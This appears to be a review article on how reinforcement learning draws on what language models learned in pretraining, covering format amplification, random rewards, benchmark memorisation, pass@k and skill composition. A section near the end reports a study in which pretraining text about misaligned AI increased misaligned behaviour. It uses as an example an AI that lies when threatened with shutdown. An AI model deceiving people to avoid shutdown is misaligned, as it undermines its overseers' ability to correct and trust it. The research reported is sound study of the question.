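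The researchers found the same pattern when they trained small transformers to multiply five-digit numbers. With written working in 25% of the examples, greedy accuracy stayed near zero during pretraining and rose rapidly during reinforcement learning. But with seven-digit numbers and working in only 10% of the examples, the model did not learn the long solutions in any of three runs, so reinforcement learning could not amplify them.

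Tsilivis and colleagues also tested Llama models, which had already gone through ordinary pretraining. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, keeping the written reasoning in only 5% of the examples. Its accuracy levelled off below that of a model fine-tuned on examples that all kept their reasoning. GRPO soon closed this gap, even when fine-tuning had made only a single pass over the examples, and the answers grew longer.

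Accuracy then kept rising beyond that level, and the answers no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples. The researchers suspect the model was now drawing on its pretraining. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the Llama models fine-tuned with the least reasoning improved most in relative terms. That result is harder to interpret because Meta had probably already trained these versions of Llama heavily on MATH.

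### One format displaces the others

In the parity task, the solution that wins is obvious in advance. Real training text contains many ways to solve a problem, each with its own accuracy. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on general mathematical text plus up to three sets of solved problems in recognisable formats:

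- TinyGSM has 12.3 million problems, each solved by a short Python function.
- OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million problems, solved by code between special tags.
- OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million problems, solved in ordinary language.

The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. They mainly used PPO, an earlier algorithm related to GRPO. Before the end of its first pass over the questions, a 150-million-parameter model trained on all three sets was writing almost entirely in TinyGSM's format. Most of its gain in accuracy came during the same period. Its pass@64, the share of problems solved by at least one of 64 attempts, had fallen slightly by the end of training.

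Reinforcement learning doesn't always amplify the format that was most common at the start. One small model initially wrote 62% of its answers in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, but ended up using TinyGSM's. In most runs, the model ended up using the format that had been most accurate before reinforcement learning. This fits the update rule, since answers in a more accurate format earn above-average rewards more often.

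In one exception, the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining. The model began with similar shares, and TinyGSM's format was again more accurate, but OpenMathInstruct1's format took over and overall accuracy dropped. Rewards alone can't explain this result, which Zhao and colleagues call a failure of reinforcement learning.

Which format reinforcement learning amplifies also depends on the size of the model. After pretraining on all three sets, the 1-billion-parameter model settled on ordinary language, although this was initially its rarest format and TinyGSM's was more accurate. The researchers link this to the larger model being better at solving problems in words. Accuracy within each format can change during training, so a format that starts behind may overtake the others if the model can improve more in it.

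With a stronger KL penalty, the small model still gave some answers in ordinary language. Its single-attempt accuracy was about the same as with the weaker penalty, and its pass@64 no longer fell. Removing the penalty made little difference, presumably because the original penalty was already weak.

Reinforcement learning also narrowed the style within a format. A model that had seen only TinyGSM used both single and double quotation marks around its notes in the code, but it settled on one kind during reinforcement learning, even though the choice doesn't affect whether the program works.

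The gains were not just a matter of format. Zhao and colleagues tested the 1-billion-parameter models on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, after training them on the easier GSM8K questions:

| Solved problems in pretraining | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8% | 9.6% |
| TinyGSM and four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | 8.6% | 12.6% |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4% | 43.6% |
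| All three sets | 33.4% | 43.8% |

The same reinforcement learning added about 10 percentage points for models whose pretraining text included OpenMathInstruct2, and 4 or 5 for the others. OpenMathInstruct2 contains many problems modelled on those in MATH, so the pretraining text affected both the starting point and the size of the improvement.

### Habits of checking and starting again

Two models with similar starting scores can improve by very different amounts under the same reinforcement learning. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models began with low scores, but after 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and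 Llama about 30%.

Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' reasoning: checking results, abandoning an approach that isn't working, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen already showed all four more often than Llama before reinforcement learning. But the two models differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't establish that these habits caused the difference. The researchers therefore changed Llama's habits and repeated the training.

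Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that displayed the habits. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama did as well as Qwen, even when all the example solutions ended in wrong answers. When the reasoning in the examples was replaced with empty space or meaningless filler, Llama scored only about 30 to 35%, so longer answers alone were not enough. When Llama had learned all four habits, reinforcement learning led it to check results and change approach more often, but to set intermediate goals and work backwards less often.

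These examples were all about Countdown, so the researchers also tried more general text. They searched OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, for documents that showed the habits and for others that mostly lacked them. A larger Qwen model rewrote both groups as questions, thoughts and answers, giving two training sets of 8.3 million tokens each. When Llama was first trained further with next-token prediction on the set with the habits, reinforcement learning brought it to about Qwen's level. When it was trained on the other set, reinforcement learning led to little improvement.

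This comparison is strong evidence that the habits matter, because both sets had the same format and length and were rewritten by the same model. The amount of text needed was also strikingly small compared with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. But the researchers measured the effect only on Countdown, which rewards trial and error more than most tasks do.

### Improvement from random rewards

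If reinforcement learning mostly brings out what a model has already learned, even a poor reward might sometimes work. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen for mathematics. It started at 49.4% on MATH-500. After 300 steps of GRPO, its accuracy had risen by:

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
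| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| Nothing: each answer had a 50% chance of a reward | 21.4 |
| Any answer written inside a box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little or got worse when trained with rewards unrelated to correctness. Shao and colleagues trace much of the difference between these models and Qwen2.5-Math to Qwen's frequent use of code. In 65% of its answers, Qwen2.5-Math wrote Python code and made up the output because it couldn't run the code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%.

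Writing code while reasoning helps this model. When the researchers made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose to 64.4% without further training. The same opening lowered the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model from 36.8% to 15.2%. Making code more common therefore helps only a model that earlier training has made good at reasoning in code.

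Random rewards can make some kinds of answer more common, even though they should push each kind up as often as down. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this effect to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one batch can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the upper limit of 1.08, but downward pushes stop counting once it falls to 0.72. A token with a probability of 0.01 can reach both limits, 0.012 and 0.008. Over many random pushes, this difference favours tokens that were already common.

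When the researchers turned clipping off, random rewards no longer raised accuracy reliably, and in some runs it fell. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the bias from clipping is too small to matter, and that stronger models benefit from random rewards because they make fewer mistakes for those rewards to reinforce.

### Had Qwen seen the test?

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen had seen the MATH-500 test problems in pretraining. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing part exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen model also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, it reproduced none of the missing parts and answered only 2% correctly.

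*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that meaningless rewards switch a model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. To test this kind of explanation, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that Qwen couldn't have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved its accuracy on them, random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. Results on recent competition problems also point to memorisation. On AIME 2025, which appeared after the models' training data ended, the weak and meaningless rewards in Shao and colleagues' experiments changed Qwen's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

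Wu and colleagues found another flaw in the original measurements. Qwen's base models scored much lower when the prompt used the official chat format, which they had not learned to use. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the accuracy Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had without that format.

Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, however. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, took copies of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model from different points in its training and applied the same reinforcement learning to each. They used newly generated arithmetic word problems, so the model couldn't have stored the answers. The average gains, in percentage points, were:

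| Point in OLMo-2's training | Starting accuracy | Gain with correct rewards | Gain with random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 34 billion tokens | near zero | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of pretraining (3,896 billion tokens) | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| After 5 billion more tokens of selected text | 13.5% | not compared here | 26.8 |

Individual runs varied widely around the last average, with four of the eight reaching between 59% and 77.5%. Later, the average gain from random rewards was sometimes negative, and it exceeded 10 points in only three of the twelve tests. These results support Wu and colleagues' view that random rewards are unreliable, but they count against their explanation, since some runs improved greatly on unpublished problems.

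Mao and colleagues also tested whether stronger models benefit only because they write better answers. They took the model from the end of pretraining and the one trained on 5 billion more tokens, and trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the weaker model, the weaker model gained 0.6 points on average and the stronger one 4.5. When they came from the stronger model, the weaker model gained 2.9 points and the stronger one 13.7. Within each comparison, both models were trained on the same number of mistakes that happened to earn a reward, so that number can't account for the difference.

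The effect of random rewards also depended on the prompt. When the researchers replaced each problem with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, random rewards raised one model's accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never went above 23%. The instruction probably leads the model to write in the style of a mathematical solution, which random rewards can then reinforce.

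*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes the question as open, partly because the experiments use different models, prompts and clipping settings. The explanations are also compatible, since memorised test problems can inflate the gains on old benchmarks while useful habits from earlier training produce some of the gains on new problems.

### Preparing a model for reinforcement learning

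The 5 billion tokens that changed OLMo-2's response were part of midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. Midtraining usually continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more carefully chosen mix of text. Developers can use it to make particular solutions and habits common enough for rewards to act on.

A model's score before reinforcement learning is a poor guide to how much it will improve. Two copies of OLMo-2 both solved 3.5% of Mao and colleagues' arithmetic problems. After identical training with correct rewards, one copy's best run reached 8.5% and the other's reached 55%. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) therefore proposes separately measuring how often a model writes a complete correct solution in many attempts and whether it can carry out each step. In experiments with three small models, some could do every step reliably but learned nothing from reinforcement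 learning because they never wrote a complete solution. Adding a modest number of complete examples fixed this, as a few long solutions did in the parity task.

Companies now use midtraining on a large scale. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA prepared models to work as programming agents, which edit files, run tests and correct their own errors. The midtraining mix was 41% proposed code changes with the discussions around them, 20% whole software projects, 20% repeated pretraining text and 10% records of agents at work, with smaller amounts of other material. After midtraining on 500 billion tokens of this mix and then supervised fine-tuning, one model solved 64.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software problems. With the same fine-tuning but no midtraining, it solved 60.7%.

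The records of agents at work raised the score by more than their share of the mix would suggest. In an earlier trial with 100 billion tokens, the model scored 59.7% without midtraining, 60.5% with a mix that excluded these records, and 63.5% with the full mix. Singhal and colleagues still kept the records to a small share, because too much text resembling fine-tuning examples can reduce what a model later gains from reinforcement learning. They tested the models only up to the end of supervised fine-tuning, so their results don't show how much this mix improves reinforcement learning.

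### Text about how AI systems behave

Training text also describes AI systems, including fictional ones that deceive or harm people. A reward for solving equations does little to discourage a model from behaving this way in other tasks. When reinforcement learning penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, answers that earn equal rewards keep their earlier proportions at the optimum. Behaviour that the reward doesn't measure could therefore continue to reflect the pretraining text.

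In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the first controlled study of this question. They pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on text with different amounts of material about AI systems behaving badly or well. They then measured how often the models showed misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what people want from them.

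Tice and colleagues found that adding more synthetic documents about misaligned AI to the pretraining text notably increased misaligned behaviour, while adding more about well-behaved AI lowered the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training reduced these effects but didn't remove them. They call the pattern self-fulfilling misalignment or alignment, because models come to behave as their training text describes AI systems behaving. They recommend that developers consider a model's conduct as well as its ability when choosing pretraining text.

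Next-token prediction offers a simple explanation for the effect before post-training. If most AI systems in the training text lie when threatened with shutdown, a model continuing a story about a threatened AI system should usually make it lie. A base model's score may therefore partly reflect what it predicts about AI characters in general. It is more important that some of the effect survived post-training, because post-training is meant to give a model a settled way of behaving.

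The size of the effect in commercial models is uncertain. The researchers deliberately raised the share of such documents, so their results show that this text can change a model's behavior, but not how much the ordinary mix of web text changes it. Their models were also small by current standards. Large developers' post-training, much of which targets behavior directly, might weaken the effect further.

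## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the base model lacked

In the parity task, the model could already write the long solution, and reinforcement learning only made it common. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can also give a model abilities that its base model lacked. One failed attempt doesn't prove that the base model lacks an ability, since it might solve the problem on the hundredth try. Most studies therefore let both the base model and the model trained with reinforcement learning attempt each problem many times.

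### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of $k$ attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. For a single problem with success rate $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, which is also the chance that a GRPO group of $k$ answers contains at least one correct answer.

Researchers don't know $p$, and putting a measured success rate into this formula gives a result that is too low on average. Instead they collect $n$ attempts, where $n$ is at least $k$, count the $c$ correct ones and calculate

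$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. Suppose a model gets 2 of 16 attempts right. There are 1,820 ways to pick four of the 16, and 1,001 of them include only wrong attempts, so pass@4 is 1 − 1,001/1,820 = 0.45. The simpler formula, with $p$ = 2/16, gives 0.41. A model's benchmark score is its average pass@$k$ over all the problems.

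A model can lead at one attempt and trail at many. Imagine a benchmark in which half the problems are easy and half are hard. The base model solves easy problems on 20% of attempts and hard ones on 2%. Training raises the first figure to 80% but lowers the second to 0.1%:

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 40% |
| 4 | 33% | 50% |
| 16 | 62% | 51% |
| 128 | 96% | 56% |

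The trained model is far better for anyone who asks only once, but it has nearly lost the hard problems.

### Base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with up to 32 billion parameters, to versions trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers. On the mathematics benchmarks, the trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and then overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The results were similar for programming problems and problems with images.

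In one training run, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On AIME 2024, the base model had solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model find right answers in fewer attempts, but that the base model could already do the reasoning. On this view, known as sharpening, training concentrates probability on some of the solutions that the base model could already write, at the expense of others.

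The ordinary reward encourages this. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, point out that raising a success rate from near zero to 0.1 earns as much as raising it from 0.9 to 1, and the second is usually much easier for a model. They work out what changes if training maximises pass@k instead, with a KL penalty. At the optimum, a right answer then counts for

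$$k(1-p^*)^{k-1}$$

times its ordinary reward, where $p^*$ is the success rate after training. For $k=8$, the multiplier is 3.8 on a problem that the model solves 10% of the time, and less than a millionth on one that it solves 90% of the time. Almost all the pressure moves to the hard problems.

Yue and colleagues also offer more direct evidence that the base model could have written the trained model's answers. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, and found that the base model predicted the trained model's answers about as well as the most predictable of its own. But they did this for only two problems, and an average over tokens can hide a few improbable but decisive ones. If the base model gives 990 tokens of a 1,000-token answer a probability of 0.9 and the other ten a probability of 0.01, the answer's perplexity is 1.16, only slightly above the 1.11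 it would have if every token had a probability of 0.9. Yet the base model would make those ten choices together only once in $10^{20}$ attempts.

Lucky guesses may also inflate the base models' scores at large $k$, but they don't account for the whole pattern. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would solve 23% of the problems within 256 attempts and 64% within 1,024. Base models vary their answers more than RL-trained models, which gives them more chances to guess right. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had written at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 school mathematics problems and for five of six AIME problems that they could judge. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

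More fundamentally, no finite number of attempts can prove that a model lacks an ability. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average has only a 2.5% chance of solving it within 256. With unlimited attempts, every model would score 100%, because the softmax gives every possible text some probability. The claim that a base model can solve a problem therefore means little without a limit on the number of attempts, and whether the claim is true can depend on that limit.

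Training might also have stopped too early. Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms and raised the number of answers sampled per training question from 8 to 32, but the base model still solved more problems at large $k$. They left open whether much more training would change this. Supervised fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, however, produced a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that beat its base model at every number of attempts, so the network could learn more than pretraining had taught it.

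### Sharpening without rewards

If reinforcement learning did nothing except sharpen the base model's distribution, then sharpening it directly should give the same improvement. Power sampling, which Karan and Du proposed in 2025, does this without any training. It raises the probability of each whole text to a power $\alpha$ and rescales:

$$\pi_\alpha(y)=\frac{\pi(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'}\pi(y')^\alpha}$$

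Lowering the temperature sharpens the probabilities for each token separately, while power sampling also takes into account the text that can follow. Suppose a model starts an answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. A has ten equally likely continuations, and B has only one. Each full text starting with A then has a probability of 0.06, and the one starting with B has a probability of 0.4. With $\alpha=4$, the equivalent temperature of 0.25 raises the chance of starting with A to 84%, because A is the more likely first token. Power sampling starts with B 99.5% of the time, because the text with B is the most likely full text.

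Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible texts, so power sampling approximates the result with a method called Markov chain Monte Carlo. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. The sampler picks a position at random, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. If the new version is more probable than the old one, the sampler keeps it. If it is less probable, the sampler keeps it only sometimes. With $\alpha=4$, it keeps a version half as probable with a chance of $(1/2)^3$, or one in eight.
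4. The sampler repeats the second and third steps many times.

Karan and Du reported results close to those of GRPO on MATH-500. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested the method on harder problems as well. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, with no supervised fine-tuning first, and gave every method the same limit of 8,192 tokens per answer. The accuracies were:

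| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 71.1% | 10.0% | 9.6% |
| Base model, greedy decoding | 71.8% | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| Base model, power sampling | 73.5% | 9.6% | 13.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 84.4% | 23.1% | 22.9% |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 18% of the gain from reinforcement learning for this model, and 19% and 27% for two others. On AIME, it gave no consistent gain over ordinary sampling and no meaningful gain over greedy decoding. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model did slightly worse with power sampling than without it.

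The sampler may cause part of this failure. With power sampling, the share of AIME answers that never reached a final result rose from 12% to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 7% to 13%. A better sampler or a higher token limit might improve the results. But sharpening itself should also lead to repetition, because a model gives very high probability to text that repeats what it has just written.

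### Borrowing one token in twenty-five

Zhang and colleagues then tried to find where in an answer the gain comes from. At each position, they gave the base model and the trained model the same text so far. The base model sampled the next token as usual unless the two models disagreed on the most likely one, in which case the decoder used the trained model's first choice. This happened at about 4% of positions.

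They ran this on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each:

| How the answer came about | Pass@1 | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, with "Alright" forced as the first word | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's own first choice where the two disagree | 14.7% | 51% |
| The trained model's first choice where the two disagree | 18.4% | 90.5% |
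| Trained model alone | 19.3% | 100% |

"Alright" appears because the trained model habitually opens with "Alright, I have this problem". This single word recovers a third of the gain, which suggests that reinforcement learning partly worked by starting the model in the right style of answer, much as the forced opening about Python did for Qwen2.5-Math. The later tokens contributed more. Each borrowed token also becomes part of the context for everything after it, so a few can redirect a whole answer. Answers with borrowed tokens averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly as long as the trained model's and almost twice as long as the base model's.

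Zhang and colleagues examined 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and words like "Wait" and "Alright" made up less than 3%. When "Wait" was inserted by a fixed rule, accuracy fell to 4.5%. The trained model uses the word often, but the benefit evidently comes from where it is placed.

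These results count against pure sharpening. Lowering the temperature never changes which token ranks first, so it can't explain the borrowed tokens, none of which the base model ranked first. Power sampling can change the ranking, but it didn't help on AIME. The training must therefore have favoured some continuations because they led to right answers, even where the base model ranked others higher. The formula for the penalised optimum predicts this, since the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ depends on a text's reward and not on how probable the text was before training.

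That still doesn't amount to a new ability. The base model may have ranked the borrowed token a close second, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that it could never have written the correct answers. With 256 attempts per problem, their base model caught up with the trained model at about 61%, as Yue and colleagues had also found. The mixture of the two solved 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model could be chance. So the trained model's choices can apparently help on a wider range of problems than it solves alone, because it varies its answers too little.

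### Learning to combine skills

A model that can do every step of a long solution can still almost never complete the whole solution. If it has a 30% chance of getting each of ten steps right, it solves the problem about once in 170,000 attempts. If training raises that chance to 90% per step, it succeeds 35% of the time. This would look like a new ability, because the model before training would probably fail even with 1,024 attempts, but training only made it more reliable at steps it could already do.

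Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether a model that knows two functions can learn to apply one to the result of the other. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings and gave them names like "func_16" that don't reveal what the functions do. One function deletes repeated neighbouring letters and turns "hello" into "helo". Another appends the reversed string, which would turn "helo" into "helooleh".

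Llama 3.1 8B first learned the single functions by fine-tuning on its own correct answers. It could see a function's definition when it wrote those answers, but the researchers removed the definition before fine-tuning, so the model had to learn what each name stood for. Then came a second stage on nested functions, with a reward for the right output and nothing else. The test problems nested functions that this stage had left out. Accuracy afterwards was:

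| Second stage | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near zero |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to pairs | 15% | under 3% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Accuracy on problems with four nested functions rose from 1% to 15%, although the training problems never nested more than two. On problems with five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 points at 1,024. On problems with one or two functions, the lead shrank with more attempts, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems can therefore hide a real gain on the hard ones.

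More reliable single steps can't explain all of this. More than half of the starting model's answers to three-function problems ignored the nesting, for instance by working out one function and stopping. After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, no answers did this, and most of the remaining mistakes were slips within a single function. The improvement also carried over to Countdown, the game with numbers and a target. For a model that had already learned simple Countdown problems, training on nested strings raised accuracy on three-number problems from 17% to 35%. A model without that earlier Countdown training failed completely.

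In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a transformer on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, so they knew everything in its training data. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final results. The model first became better at applying single rules, then began to merge several rewrites into one valid step and reuse these shortcuts. It then solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. When the model was instead fine-tuned on its own correct answers, its gains levelled off early and it produced many shortcuts that broke the rules. After reinforcement learning on a task about simplifying logic circuits, Qwen3-4B also found compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found within 1,024 attempts before.

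Other studies found that models don't automatically combine skills they learned separately. In *OMEGA* (2025), models became good at two mathematical skills through reinforcement learning but still nearly always failed on problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the training problems, none of which rewarded combining skills. Their own model also failed when it trained only on single functions. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), He, Li and colleagues found that training three models on single operations, such as inserting one number into a list, hardly helped them with a series of insertions and deletions, whereas training on the series helped with both.

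Papers disagree more sharply about whether the model needs to have seen any combinations before reinforcement learning begins. *Select and Improve* (2026) fine-tuned models on algebra problems and then rewarded them for solving chains of three to five problems. If the fine-tuning had included some chains of two, reinforcement learning extended the skill to longer chains. If it had included none, reinforcement learning achieved nothing, even though the models had every skill the chains required. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. A possible explanation is that Llama, which had been trained on a great deal of code, could already solve some of the two-function problems given enough attempts, as Yuan and colleagues' curves show. It therefore had successes to learn from, and what it learned carried over to deeper nesting.

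Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, observed this kind of extension within Countdown. They represented each solution as a tree of operations. After reinforcement learning, the models solved problems that had more numbers, or differently shaped trees, than those in training. The models reused parts of solutions in new arrangements, but some arrangements were much harder than others with the same number of steps. They learned shallow trees such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deep ones, and trees with a long chain on the right-hand side stayed difficult.

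### Longer training and earlier training

Most of the models that Yue and colleagues tested had trained fairly briefly on a narrow set of problems. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science questions, logic puzzles and instructions. Like DeepSeek, they kept a KL penalty but replaced the reference model from time to time. On many tasks the trained model still beat the starting model when both had many attempts, and it solved some puzzles that the starting model never solved. The improvement was greatest where the starting model had been weakest. On some mathematics benchmarks where the starting model was already strong, pass@k at large $k$ stayed flat or fell.

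In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning much earlier in training. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, including a lot of mathematics, and ran reinforcement learning directly on checkpoints saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised GSM8K accuracy from about 2% to about 18% and also raised pass@32 substantially. When the researchers did supervised fine-tuning first, it greatly increased pass@32, and reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32.

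Bansal and colleagues infer that sharpening is a side effect of the usual order of training, in which the model is first fine-tuned on solutions to the same questions and so has little left to discover during reinforcement learning. Their comparison supports this for their own models, but it doesn't fit the other evidence as a general rule. The mathematics models in Yue and colleagues' study and the model Zhang and colleagues trained went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, and they still lost their lead at large $k$. The *ProRL* model extended its range even though it had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

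The number of attempts may account for some of the difference. Zhang and colleagues' trained model was more than 8 points ahead of its base model at 64 attempts and drew level only at 256, so a rise in pass@32 doesn't rule out the base model overtaking with more attempts. The state of the base model probably matters too. A model trained on 4 billion tokens solves very few problems however many attempts it gets, so nearly any progress will widen the range of problems it can solve. Modern Qwen base models were trained on trillions of tokens and can solve most benchmark problems given enough attempts, so they have more range to lose than to gain.

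Early reinforcement learning was also less dependable than these averages suggest. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs didn't improve at all, and Bansal and colleagues' GSM8K figures come from the runs that did. On the harder MATH problems, early reinforcement learning did worse than supervised fine-tuning. Even on GSM8K, fine-tuning did better at 8 and 32 attempts when it used about 23 solutions per question instead of the one used in the main experiments. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding, from a model that learned from DeepSeek-R1, that outside solutions can widen the range of problems a model can solve in ways that its own attempts don't.

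### Three starting points

Qu argues that the question has no single answer, because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the model can do beforehand. There are three cases:

- **Complete solutions are within reach.** The model already writes them now and then, and reinforcement learning makes them reliable. Pass@1 rises a lot, and pass@k at large $k$ rises little.
- **Only the component skills are present.** The model can do each step but rarely or never puts the steps together. Reinforcement learning can teach it to, provided that some complete solutions turn up during training.
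- **A component skill is missing.** Reinforcement learning finds almost nothing to reward, and the model needs other training first.

Most of Yue and colleagues' benchmarks belong to the first case, and Yuan and colleagues' nested functions belong to the second. The boundaries between the cases depend on how many attempts training allows.

To test the scheme, Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any tens. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Each problem combined two to four operations, with both F and G among them, and an answer earned a reward only if every intermediate string was right. Three small models received different supervised examples and then the same reinforcement learning. Their pass@1 on new problems, before and after reinforcement learning, was:

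| Supervised examples | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| F only, then 300 combinations | 0.3 → 17% | 0.1 → 23% | 0.5 → 40% |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0% | 0 → 48% | 0 → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6 → 45% | 55 → 98% | 5 → 31% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75 → 99% | 96 → 99% | 19 → 87% |

The two Qwen models in the third row could do F and G perfectly but learned nothing, as described earlier. Gemma had also failed every test problem in 64 attempts, yet it improved. The likely reason, which Qu found in the training records, is that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning. Those few successes were apparently enough to start from. A score of zero on a benchmark therefore doesn't show that a model will earn no rewards in training.

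Reinforcement learning also enabled Qwen2.5 to solve many problems that it had previously failed in all 64 attempts. Its pass@64 in the last row rose from 53% to 97%. Qwen3's pass@64 in the same row started at 89%, and most of its improvement was in pass@1, which means it mainly became more reliable on problems it could already solve.

The scheme's weaker part is its measurement of component skills. The models in the second row scored nearly zero when Qu asked them to do G on its own, yet they used G correctly in some complete solutions. A test of isolated skills can therefore miss a skill that the model has. Qu accepts that these tests haven't yet been shown to predict anything beyond what the count of complete solutions predicts, and in this experiment that count explained the outcomes well enough by itself.

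### From small open models to frontier training

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and much of it from artificial tasks. The few studies that compare model sizes have conflicting results. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) merged pairs of mathematics problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. Training on the merged problems gave higher average scores than training on ordinary ones, by 3 to 4 points in models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and by more than 10 points in one with 30 billion. The last figure is somewhat doubtful, because the 30-billion-parameter model did worse than the 14-billion one when both trained on ordinary problems. The scores are also for single attempts, so they can't show whether training widened the range of problems the models could solve.

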